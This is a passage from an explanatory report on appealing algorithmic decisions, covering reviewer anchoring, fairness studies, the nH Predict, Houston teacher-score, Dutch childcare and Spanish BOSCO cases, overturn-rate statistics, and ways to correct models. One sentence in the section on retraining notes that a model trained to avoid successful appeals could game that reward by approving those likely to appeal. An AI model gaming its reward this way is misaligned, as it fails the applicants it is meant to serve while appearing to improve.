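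Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's output may still not be independent of it. In a pilot study, participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model gave first estimates closer to its predictions than other participants did. They had probably learned the weights from earlier apartments and applied them. After several hundred files, a bank's reviewer may similarly have learned to judge applicants the way the model does. Hiding the model's output on the next file would then achieve little.

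### Whether a procedure seems fair

Research on the people affected mostly measures whether a procedure seems fair to them. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people an invented case in which a bank refuses a loan to an applicant called Kim. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked the model's low-confidence decisions, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. The explanation listed the weight of each item in Kim's application and the changes that would have led to approval.

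Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer. They accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings, after excluding variation due to the other factors. A right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and accounted for 14% of the variation in those ratings on the same measure. Oversight by an employee had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The purpose of the loan had no detectable effect on these overall ratings either.

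Even with an appeal, participants didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of Kim's voice in the process was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with one form of appeal, and −0.65 with the other.

The two forms got similar ratings for the procedure as a whole, but they would correct different errors. In one, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would decide again. This would help Aisha, who could supply her true debt-to-income ratio, but not the ski instructor, because the model would again give her correct file a score of 0.3. In the other, a new person would decide using the information Kim had already provided. That might help the instructor, but the reviewer could repeat the bank's mistake about Aisha unless they recalculated the ratio from her original documents.

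Fairness ratings can't reveal this difference, because participants only read that an appeal was available and couldn't tell whether Kim's refusal was wrong. A bank whose reviewers confirmed every refusal could have received the same scores. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later study of who should make the decision, also concerns perceived fairness.

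Sometimes an appeal doesn't even improve people's perceptions. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several appeal designs in a large online experiment on how people experience contesting a social media platform's decisions against them. None of the designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. This may differ from the result about Kim because participants in this experiment wrote appeals, while those in the study by Yurrita and colleagues read about a stranger who could appeal.

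Some of the complaints were also too broad for a reviewer of one decision to resolve. People objected to the decision, but also to the goal of moderating content, the idea of automating it, and the inconsistency of the system. Similarly, in a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Of these, 28 mentioned the factors and their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI.

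Neither experiment measured how many wrong decisions an appeal would reverse, and people's opinions of an appeal may not reflect how many errors it corrects. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Are (2025) studied people who had actually used automated appeals after losing content or accounts. She too examined users' perceptions, but she also identified loopholes in the appeals that leave room for discrimination.

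### What people need in order to object

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. The interviews were about a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use by January 2024. After a neighbor or a rental platform reported an address, the system would estimate the probability of an illegal holiday rental, and officials would decide whether to investigate. Each participant read an invented letter from their own city, which accused them of renting out their home illegally and warned of a penalty of up to €21,750.

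All the participants most wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers gave them a SHAP-style explanation, in which the street code added 3.87 to the risk, an anonymous report 2.5 and the floor area 0.63. This didn't give participants what they needed. One responded, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could compare it with what they had done.

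An owner with a license could object easily by producing it, but one who had never rented out the home would have to prove that something hadn't happened. Some participants began to question more than the system's output, but only in this second situation. Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they weren't sure how they would use the information. Those with experience in AI fairness were willing to challenge the weights, the choice of features and the way the developers had built the system.

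Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted one who understood AI. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, similar to the case workers Huang and Grote propose. Participants agreed that they should not be responsible for correcting the AI's mistakes. One suggested that employees challenge the AI's output before sending anyone a letter, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a false accusation.

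Some participants thought that people who had received the same letter could compare their cases and look for repeated errors, which could reveal a conflict that no single case shows. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes under a policy that required people to use their real names. He knew the rule and his own name, so he had a good idea of what had gone wrong. But he couldn't have learned from his account alone that the platform's algorithms were systematically suspending Native Americans with names like his. That became clear only when other users had the same experience. Similarly, the ski instructor might learn from colleagues in their first winter that the lender had approved them.

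The interviews are better evidence of what people want than of what would help them. An owner who got the policy, the evidence and an expert adviser might still fail to spot the city's mistake. The letter was invented, and the researchers found some participants through personal contacts and posters at their own institution.

### Ten files in a hundred

Participants in the experiments had little at stake. Those who priced apartments received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, however accurate they were. Officials might check more carefully than they did if held accountable for mistakes, or less carefully if given a daily quota. An applicant who could lose a house has a strong reason to examine why she was refused, but that doesn't give her access to the model or to other people's files.

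Experimenters also need to know the right answers. During practice, participants saw the true sale price after each estimate, so they could learn how far to trust the model. Loan officers rarely find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

Few experiments plant a rule violation for participants to find. The three-bathroom apartment exposed a mistake in the model, but the mistake broke no rule, and anyone could see from the description that the apartment was odd. In 100 typical files at the invented lender, a loan officer would see about five seasonal workers with long tenure, whom the model rejects, and five with short tenure, whom it approves. None of the ten files looks wrong on its own. To notice the conflict, she would have to remember the tenure policy and compare two small groups scattered among 90 other applicants. Researchers could give loan officers files like these,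 vary whether they see the policy and the explanations, and count how many find the violation.

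## What did appeals correct in systems already in use?

Courts, regulators and journalists have examined four systems closely enough to show what happens when people challenge a decision. One predicts how long American patients will need nursing care, one rated Houston's teachers, one chose Dutch parents for extra checks, and one decides who in Spain gets a discount on electricity. The first three rely on patterns in past data, while programmers wrote the rules of the fourth by hand.

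### Nursing care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In 2024, 33 million of its members were in Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per patient, so they keep more money if they approve less care.

Medicare Advantage insurers must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers. For coverage from 2024 onward, a federal rule bars them from using more restrictive criteria than traditional Medicare does, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. The same rule requires them to judge medical necessity from the patient's own circumstances, including her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical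 notes. In February 2024 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explained that under this rule an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but may not end her care on the basis of that prediction alone.

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, makes a prediction tool called nH Predict. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. That makes it a statistical or learned system, though the company has not published the method. Suppose it predicts 17 days for a patient with a broken hip, and her wound becomes infected on day 12. The prediction may be accurate on average for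 patients like her, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 without reading her notes would break the rule.

Whether UnitedHealth does this is in dispute. The lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company let nH Predict override doctors. The newsletter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), UnitedHealthcare says that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that staff use the tool to plan care.

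The news site STAT published an investigation in November 2023, and the plaintiffs filed their lawsuit the same month. A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove it, because the company introduced both together and either could have raised the rate.

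No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made any coverage decision. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law preempts most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two contract claims proceed because they depend only on the insurance documents, which say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who decides. That would not settle whether nH Predict's predictions conflict with Medicare's coverage rules.

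The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how the nH Predict tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also hand over records of its internal AI review board and of how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the company must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. But the court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, because it considered them irrelevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how staff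 used the predictions but be unable to test them.

A May 2026 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and listed December 2027 as the date when the case was expected to be ready for trial. Those dates may slip. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters here because the plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The plaintiffs objected that the request came more than a year after the deadline. On 1 September the court allowed the defense, moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, and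 told both sides to propose new dates for the rest, according to its September *Scheduling Order* (2026). Humana, another insurer that has used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit, in which arguments over class certification can run until April 2027 under a July *Scheduling Order* (2026).

Some patients got their care back by appealing, but a successful appeal may not last. One plaintiff says that UnitedHealth repeatedly cut off rehabilitation for his 82-year-old father, who was recovering from a back fracture. The plaintiffs also accuse the company of approving late-stage appeals to keep anyone from completing the process and qualifying to sue, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025).

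Federal investigators have measured how often insurers break Medicare's coverage rules, but not whether an algorithm was responsible. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. All were refusals of *prior authorization*, the approval a patient needs before receiving certain kinds of care. Reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had applied criteria that Medicare doesn't have, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough.

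AHIP, the insurers' trade association, pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 and that the reviewers had objected to only 33 of 247 denials (ThinkAdvisor, *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials*, 2022). The review also does not cover UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, which the company says began on 1 July 2019, a few weeks after the sampled denials.

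### Teacher scores in Houston

The US Constitution bars public employers from depriving someone, without due process, of a job in which they have a protected interest. Federal courts in Texas had long held that due process for teachers includes explaining the reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them.

The Houston school district used a statistical system called EVAAS, from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher added to students' test results. The system compared the students' progress with that of students elsewhere in Texas and turned the difference into a score. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts.

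A teacher couldn't check her score because it depended on the results of many students outside her class and on formulas that SAS kept secret. The district didn't have the formulas either and did not verify the scores it received. It admitted that mistakes could occur but said it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

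The problem came to light after a teachers' union and several teachers sued the district in 2014. Their expert testified that nobody outside SAS could reproduce a score without the equations, source code and assumptions.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He rejected their claim that the scores were too irrational to use, and he declined to make SAS reveal its trade secrets. He wrote that if a public agency can't provide due process while relying on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets protected.

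The two sides settled a few months later. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers couldn't verify them. The judge had not found any particular score wrong and didn't need to, because the rule protects a teacher's chance to look for an error whether or not there is one. This makes it easier to enforce than a rule on accuracy, because a teacher who had to prove her score wrong before seeing how SAS calculated it would nearly always lose.

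### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Data protection law requires Dutch authorities to process personal data lawfully and fairly, and equality law bars them from discriminating by nationality without good reason. Non-Dutch parents who live legally in the Netherlands can qualify for childcare benefits, so a parent's nationality was not in itself a sign of fraud.

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a machine learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of being incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. For several years the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and Dutch journalists later reported that a low income also raised the score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who checked an application were not shown why the model had selected it.

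The model was only one part of a much larger scandal. Many families came under suspicion without any score from the model, because investigators had targeted their childcare agency. With or without a score, officials often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own contribution might have to return the full €10,000.

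Individual objections failed for years, partly because the courts accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, a parent could not win by showing that the demand was out of proportion to her mistake. Many parents also never learned which documents were missing, or waited for an answer far longer than the law allowed.

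An objection could not have exposed the model in any case, because it concerned whether a parent had the right paperwork, and the judge saw her file but not how the tax administration had chosen it. Officials can be right about every missing receipt and still discriminate if they check foreign parents more often than Dutch ones. A lawyer who represented many families, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and journalists established the pattern by putting cases together. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

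The tax administration removed nationality from the model in 2018 and stopped using the model in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognizes as a victim. These payments came from a special compensation scheme, years after many of the parents had lost their objections.

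### Electricity discounts in Spain

A 2017 Spanish decree lists who may receive the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. The grounds include low income, a large family and a minimum pension.

Electricity companies send applicants' details to BOSCO, a government program that checks them against official records and reports whether each person qualifies. BOSCO doesn't learn from past cases. Programmers translated the decree into code by hand, so any conflict with the rules comes from a mistake in the translation or in the records.

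Civio, a Spanish organization that campaigns for open government, had built an online calculator to help people find out whether they qualified for the discount. When Civio compared the decree with documents describing BOSCO, it concluded that the program refused some people who were entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners. No court has ruled on those refusals. Civio then asked for BOSCO's source code, and the government refused, citing intellectual property and security.

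Two lower courts sided with the government. In September 2025 the Supreme Court reversed them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. The court reasoned that citizens need to be able to check how a program works when a public authority uses it to decide on people's rights. It also found that the government had not shown that disclosure would do serious enough harm. The ruling concerned access to information, so it didn't reopen any refused application.

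Source code is more useful here than it would be in the other three cases. A programmer can look for the line in BOSCO that handles widows' pensions and compare it with the decree. If the Dutch tax administration had published only the code that trained its model, a reader would have learned that nationality was an input, but would have needed the trained model to find out how much it raised the score.

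### How many denials do appeals reverse?

Of the four systems, only Medicare Advantage belongs to a program with regular statistics on appeals. They cover all prior authorization decisions, whether or not an algorithm played a part. KFF counted 52.8 million decisions in 2024, the newest year available. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that reached appeal. The share of all denials that an appeal reversed was therefore

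$$0.115 \times 0.807 \approx 0.093,$$

or about 9.3%. That is some 380,000 denials. Insurers upheld about 90,000 more, and nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million. Even the 9.3% is slightly generous, because KFF also counts partial reversals. A patient who asked for 14 therapy sessions, got ten and then won two more on appeal would be among the successes.

The same multiplication gives quite different results for other groups of denials:

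| Denials | Appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Reversed, of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The middle row comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). That report covers 19 insurers with about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). naviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed.

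The 97% is better evidence about naviHealth's review of admissions than about the nH Predict algorithm. The inspector general's summary doesn't mention the tool, and the figure covers requests to enter a nursing facility, whereas nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. Posts about the lawsuit often call this the AI's "90% error rate", but it covers only the denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and there would be no information about the other 9,980. The 0.2% is a doubtful guide to Medicare Advantage, since KFF's appeal rate for all prior authorization denials is more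 than 50 times as high.

To see how little an overturn rate reveals about all denials, let $a$ be the share of denials that people appeal and $r$ the share of appeals they win. Assume for the moment that every appeal ends correctly. If a share $u$ of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, the error rate among all denials is

$$e = a\,r + (1-a)\,u.$$

With KFF's figures, the first term is 9.3%. But $u$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so $e$ could range from 9.3% to 97.8%. More data on appeals wouldn't narrow this range much, because that would require reviewing denials that nobody appealed.

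People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A doctor who is sure that her patient meets the rules has more reason to do the paperwork than one who thought the request was unlikely to be approved. That would make $u$ lower than the overturn rate. But illness, confusion and the burden of waiting also stop people from appealing, and these may affect the patients who most need care. Lokken's family could pay for his care themselves, but other families might have given up on it.

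Differences between insurers suggest that selection does not fully explain overturn rates. If only the strongest cases reached appeal, insurers with few appeals should have high overturn rates. Yet members of Kaiser's plans appealed only 1.6% of denials, the lowest share KFF found, and Kaiser also reversed the smallest share of appealed denials, 51.0%, compared with 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may know better what it will approve.

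A reversal based on new documents also doesn't show that the original decision was wrong. Suppose a hospital requests nursing care but forgets to attach the physical therapist's notes. The insurer denies the request, then approves it when the hospital appeals with the notes. The patient should have had the care all along, but the first reviewer may have decided correctly based on the file she had. KFF mentions missing documents as a possible reason for the high overturn rate. But missing documents don't justify every such denial, because the 2022 review found insurers asking for documents when the file was already sufficient.

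Appeals can also end in the wrong decision. The insurer decides the first appeal, and a reviewer who has seen the original denial may just confirm it. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion to the nursing-facility report, found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, with rates for individual insurers ranging from 14% to 86%. The rate alone doesn't show whether an insurer that reversed only 14% made few mistakes or refused to admit them.

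A random sample avoids the selection problem because it includes denials whether or not anyone appealed them. The 13% from the 2022 review is therefore closer to an error rate than any figure on appeals. If that rate still held in 2024, $u$ would be about 4%. The 13% error rate and the 80.7% overturn rate come from different years and rules, so this calculation shows only that they are compatible.

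The review's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many wrongful denials appeals missed. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules, as in the sample from the following June, about 195,000 were wrongly denied. Appeals would have corrected at most 44% of these, and fewer if some of the reversed denials had been correct.

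A high overturn rate is still a good reason to investigate. The inspector general concluded from the 95% rate that some patients had been refused necessary care, and was also concerned about denials that nobody appealed. Patrick Connole, in a trade newsletter, quotes AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objecting that the reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. Those variations may justify checking requests carefully, but they don't explain why insurers overturned so many denials on appeal.

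The totals can also show a pattern that no single patient could see. Insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. The inspector general asked CMS to find out why and to collect data on individual requests. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. It has begun a pilot that collects more detailed data by plan and service, and KFF says CMS expects to extend the pilot to all plans in 2027.

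### Appeals against content moderation

Social media platforms also publish appeal figures, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let users challenge moderation decisions free of charge. The European Commission reports that EU users have challenged about 165 million decisions directly with the platforms, which reversed about 30% of them. Platforms report billions of moderation decisions a year, so the reversals are a very small share of the total. However, many of those decisions concern items such as product listings that hardly anyone would contest.

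Platforms could have a lower overturn rate than Medicare insurers without making fewer mistakes, because their decisions are easier to appeal. Appealing a deleted post can take a few clicks, while appealing a denial of nursing care takes medical records and often a doctor's help. When appealing is easy, more people with weak cases will try, which lowers the overturn rate even if the number of errors stays the same.

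Users who lose an appeal to the platform can take the dispute to an independent body certified by an EU member state. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the Commission reports that they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The rate may have been this high because these users cared enough to continue and someone other than the platform was deciding, even though their cases had usually failed once already and so might be expected to be weaker.

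Missing evidence also affects these figures, this time because the platform doesn't provide it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, can rule in the user's favor by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. The case then counts as an overturned decision, even though nobody at the center has seen the post.

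## How can one successful appeal correct the model as well as the decision?

Suppose that 8,000 people apply to the invented lender in a year. The interaction its model learned between tenure and seasonal work is spurious, a result of too little data, so the lender wrongly refuses the 400 applicants who are seasonal workers with long tenure. It also refuses 3,600 people with short tenure and year-round work. If 5% of each group appeal, the lender receives 200 appeals, 20 of them from the seasonal workers. If ten reviewers divide each group's appeals equally, each reviewer decides 20 cases over the year, only two of them from seasonal workers with long tenure. She may reverse both refusals without connecting them.

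Now suppose someone puts all the appeals in one spreadsheet. The 20 seasonal workers have won, and so have 18 of the other 180 people, mostly because their files contained mistakes. Sorting the 38 successful appeals by feature values shows that 20 came from people with long tenure and seasonal work, who make up only 5% of applicants. The lender can then search its records for the same combination and find the 380 such people who never appealed.

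One appeal could have been enough if the reviewer had suspected that tenure was the problem. The reviewer could have rerun the ski instructor's file with short tenure, seen the score rise from 0.3 to 0.5, and looked for everyone else in her position. Pooling appeals is useful because reviewers often don't suspect the cause or don't have time to check it.

Institutions often have no duty to look beyond the decision being appealed. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) notes that the usual requirements for explainable systems don't include correcting the AI when an explanation exposes a fault. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people should have access to impartial review and to remedies that fix the rules as well as the outcome.

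### Finding a pattern in the appeals

A cluster of 20 appeals could be a coincidence, especially if an analyst sorts them by hundreds of combinations of features until something stands out. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a statistical test that allows for this. For each group $G$, the test compares the group's share of the reports, $\mu_G$, with its share of everyone who dealt with the system, $\mu_G^0$. It looks for evidence that

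$$\mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0,$$

where $\beta$ sets how over-represented a group must be to count as a warning. The institution updates the test after each report. The test demands more evidence when there are more groups to compare, and it also allows for the fact that the institution keeps checking.

We can apply the test to the lender's 38 successful appeals, with $\beta = 2$ and at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the lender compares only its four kinds of applicant, the test flags the seasonal workers once they account for 12 of the 38. If it has 46 yes-or-no features and compares all 4,140 combinations of two values, they must account for 14. This version of the test is only approximately valid for small numbers of reports. A stricter version raises the thresholds to 17 and 21, respectively. The seasonal workers' 20 appeals are enough in every case except the stricter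 test over all 4,140 combinations.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Patients, doctors and manufacturers had sent these reports to a US government database. The researchers ran the test on the reports in the order they arrived, comparing 29 groups defined by age and sex. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on its version and on $\beta$. If it had been running at the time, it would have flagged them between late February and 20 April 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

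This is a good result, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In 2021, someone would first have had to pick out myocarditis from all the other complaints, perhaps after reading early case studies. The speed also depended on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the fastest version of the test flagged a group within 100 reports in every shuffle, while the strictest did so in only about 20 shuffles. They also tested the method on mortgage decisions, and it again found groups already known to be worse off, but they had to assume who would report a refusal.

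The test measures who reports harm, which may differ from who suffers it. Seasonal workers, for example, might appeal more often because they have free time in the off-season. Dai and colleagues therefore assume a limit, $b$, on how much more readily a group reports harm than the average person. If the test shows that a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of $\beta$, the group experiences harm at least $\beta/b$ times as often as average. With $\beta = 2$ and $b = 1.25$, the lender would be wrongly refusing long-tenure seasonal workers at least 1.6 times as often as the average applicant.

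No such adjustment helps a group that hardly ever appeals. If only 1% of the 400 seasonal workers had appealed, they would have made four of the 22 successful appeals, too few to trigger an alarm. The test also tends to flag the larger of two groups first, even if the lender harms both to the same extent.

The spreadsheet must also contain the feature that the wronged people share. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) discusses a hospital algorithm that used patients' past health costs as a measure of their health needs. Black patients tended to cost less than others who were equally ill, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them. Cohen and colleagues argue that this bias may be invisible in any single case but obvious when a reviewer sees enough cases together. That is plausible only if the reviewer knows the patients' race and has some measure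 of how ill they were.

### What to correct, and on what evidence

Finding that 20 people share two feature values doesn't settle what the lender should change. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, note that an appeal can challenge the input, the algorithm or the output. For the cases in this report, it helps to divide the possible corrections more finely:

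| What to correct | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The record | A document that contradicts the recorded value | Aisha's payslips and loan statements |
| The decision | Proof that a correct procedure would give a different outcome | Aisha's score rises above 0.80 once the bank corrects her ratio |
| The threshold | The cost of each kind of mistake across all applicants | Defaults cost the bank less than it assumed |
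| The feature set | Repeated successes based on a fact that the model has no input for | Several newly qualified surgeons win by showing job contracts |
| The model | Wrong outputs for people who have accurate files and share feature values | The 20 seasonal workers |
| The rule | Cases where following the rule defeats its purpose | A rule that predicted risk must rise with age would endanger young cancer patients |

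The wrong correction can do a lot of damage. If the lender lowered its threshold from 0.45 to just below 0.3 to approve all 400 seasonal workers, it would also approve the 3,600 people with short tenure and year-round work, who score 0.4.

Sometimes a successful appeal should not lead to any change in the model. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) list the ways a government decision can go wrong. The training data may be biased, the software may encode the law incorrectly, the person's data may be wrong or irrelevant, or an official may misread a recommendation. But a probabilistic system will also make some mistakes when everyone has done everything right. A single successful appeal is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model unless it also reveals the cause.

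The feature set is the hardest to correct from inside the institution because the people there may not know what is missing. Cohen and colleagues think appeals are good at revealing missing information, since applicants know things about their own cases that a routine human check would overlook. In one of their examples, an algorithm ranks patients for kidney transplants partly by the distance between donor and recipient. Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might make an exception for a patient there. If reviewers make the same exception ten times, the developers should probably add it to the system so that later patients don't have to appeal.

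### Why retraining may not keep the fix

It might seem that the lender could just add the 20 corrected cases to its data and train the model again. But the model's repayment rate of 30% for this group came from old records in which 15 of 50 people repaid. Suppose the lender approves the 20 people who appealed and 16 of them repay. The combined rate is now

$$\frac{15 + 16}{50 + 20} \approx 44.3\%,$$

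which is still below the threshold of 0.45. The retrained model would refuse the next long-tenure seasonal worker, even though four out of five of those who appealed had turned out to be good borrowers. At least 17 of the 20 would have to repay before the decision changed.

If the lender instead corrects the model by hand and leaves the data alone, the fix lasts only until the next retraining, which will reproduce the same pattern from the 50 old records. Even on identical data, a new random seed can produce a model that treats some applicants differently.

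The lender also can't learn from the other 380 seasonal workers, because it never lent to them and so doesn't know whether they would have repaid. Each year it adds thousands of approved borrowers to its records but almost no seasonal workers with long tenure. The model's measured accuracy doesn't include wrongful refusals either, since the lender can only check predictions about people it approved, by seeing who defaults. It won't find out that it wrongly refused someone unless she appeals.

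This gap exists only where refusing someone prevents the outcome from occurring. A lender, for example, can learn whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. By contrast, a platform can reread a post it deleted and judge whether the deletion was correct, and a benefit agency can check an old application against the law.

Successful appeals fill the gap only partly, because people who appeal and win may be better borrowers than those who give up. Approving a random sample of the people the model refuses would be a fairer test. If the lender approved 50 randomly chosen long-tenure seasonal workers and 40 repaid, the group's repayment rate would plausibly lie between 67% and 89%, far above the threshold. But if the old estimate of a 30% repayment rate was right, about 35 of the 50 would default.

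*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal to connect appeals to the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn a high score. But a successful appeal shows that a reviewer changed her mind, not that the applicant repaid. A model trained to avoid successful appeals could reduce them by approving the people who tend to appeal, while still refusing equally good applicants who don't.

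### Editing the model and testing every new version

When a model is a readable sum, the lender can correct the faulty part without retraining. For seasonal workers, the effect of long tenure is $0.3 + c$, where $c$ is the weight of the interaction, currently −0.5. Under the tenure rule, this effect must not be negative, so $c$ must be at least −0.3. With $c = -0.3$, the instructor in her tenth winter scores 0.5, the same as her first-winter colleague, and the lender approves both. The other three kinds of applicant keep their old scores.

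GAM Changer lets users make this kind of edit to generalized additive models by reshaping part of a curve by hand. A neural network has no single number that the lender could change with such limited effects. An edit guarantees only that the model will produce the score the editor wants. If long-tenure seasonal workers really did default more often, the edit would lead the lender to make bad loans, which it would discover only by tracking whether the borrowers it approved repaid.

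The lender can use *regression tests* to keep a correction through later retraining. Programmers who fix a bug often save the input that caused it and the correct output, then test every new version of the program on that input. The lender could save the files behind its 20 successful appeals and refuse to release a new model that rejects any of them.

Only some successful appeals should become such tests. The surgeon won because of a contract that the model has no input for. A model required to approve her file as recorded would also have to approve people with the same debts and no contract. Aisha's corrected file would make a good test, but the existing model may already pass it because the error was in her record. Suitable cases are those where the file was accurate and the model still got the decision wrong.

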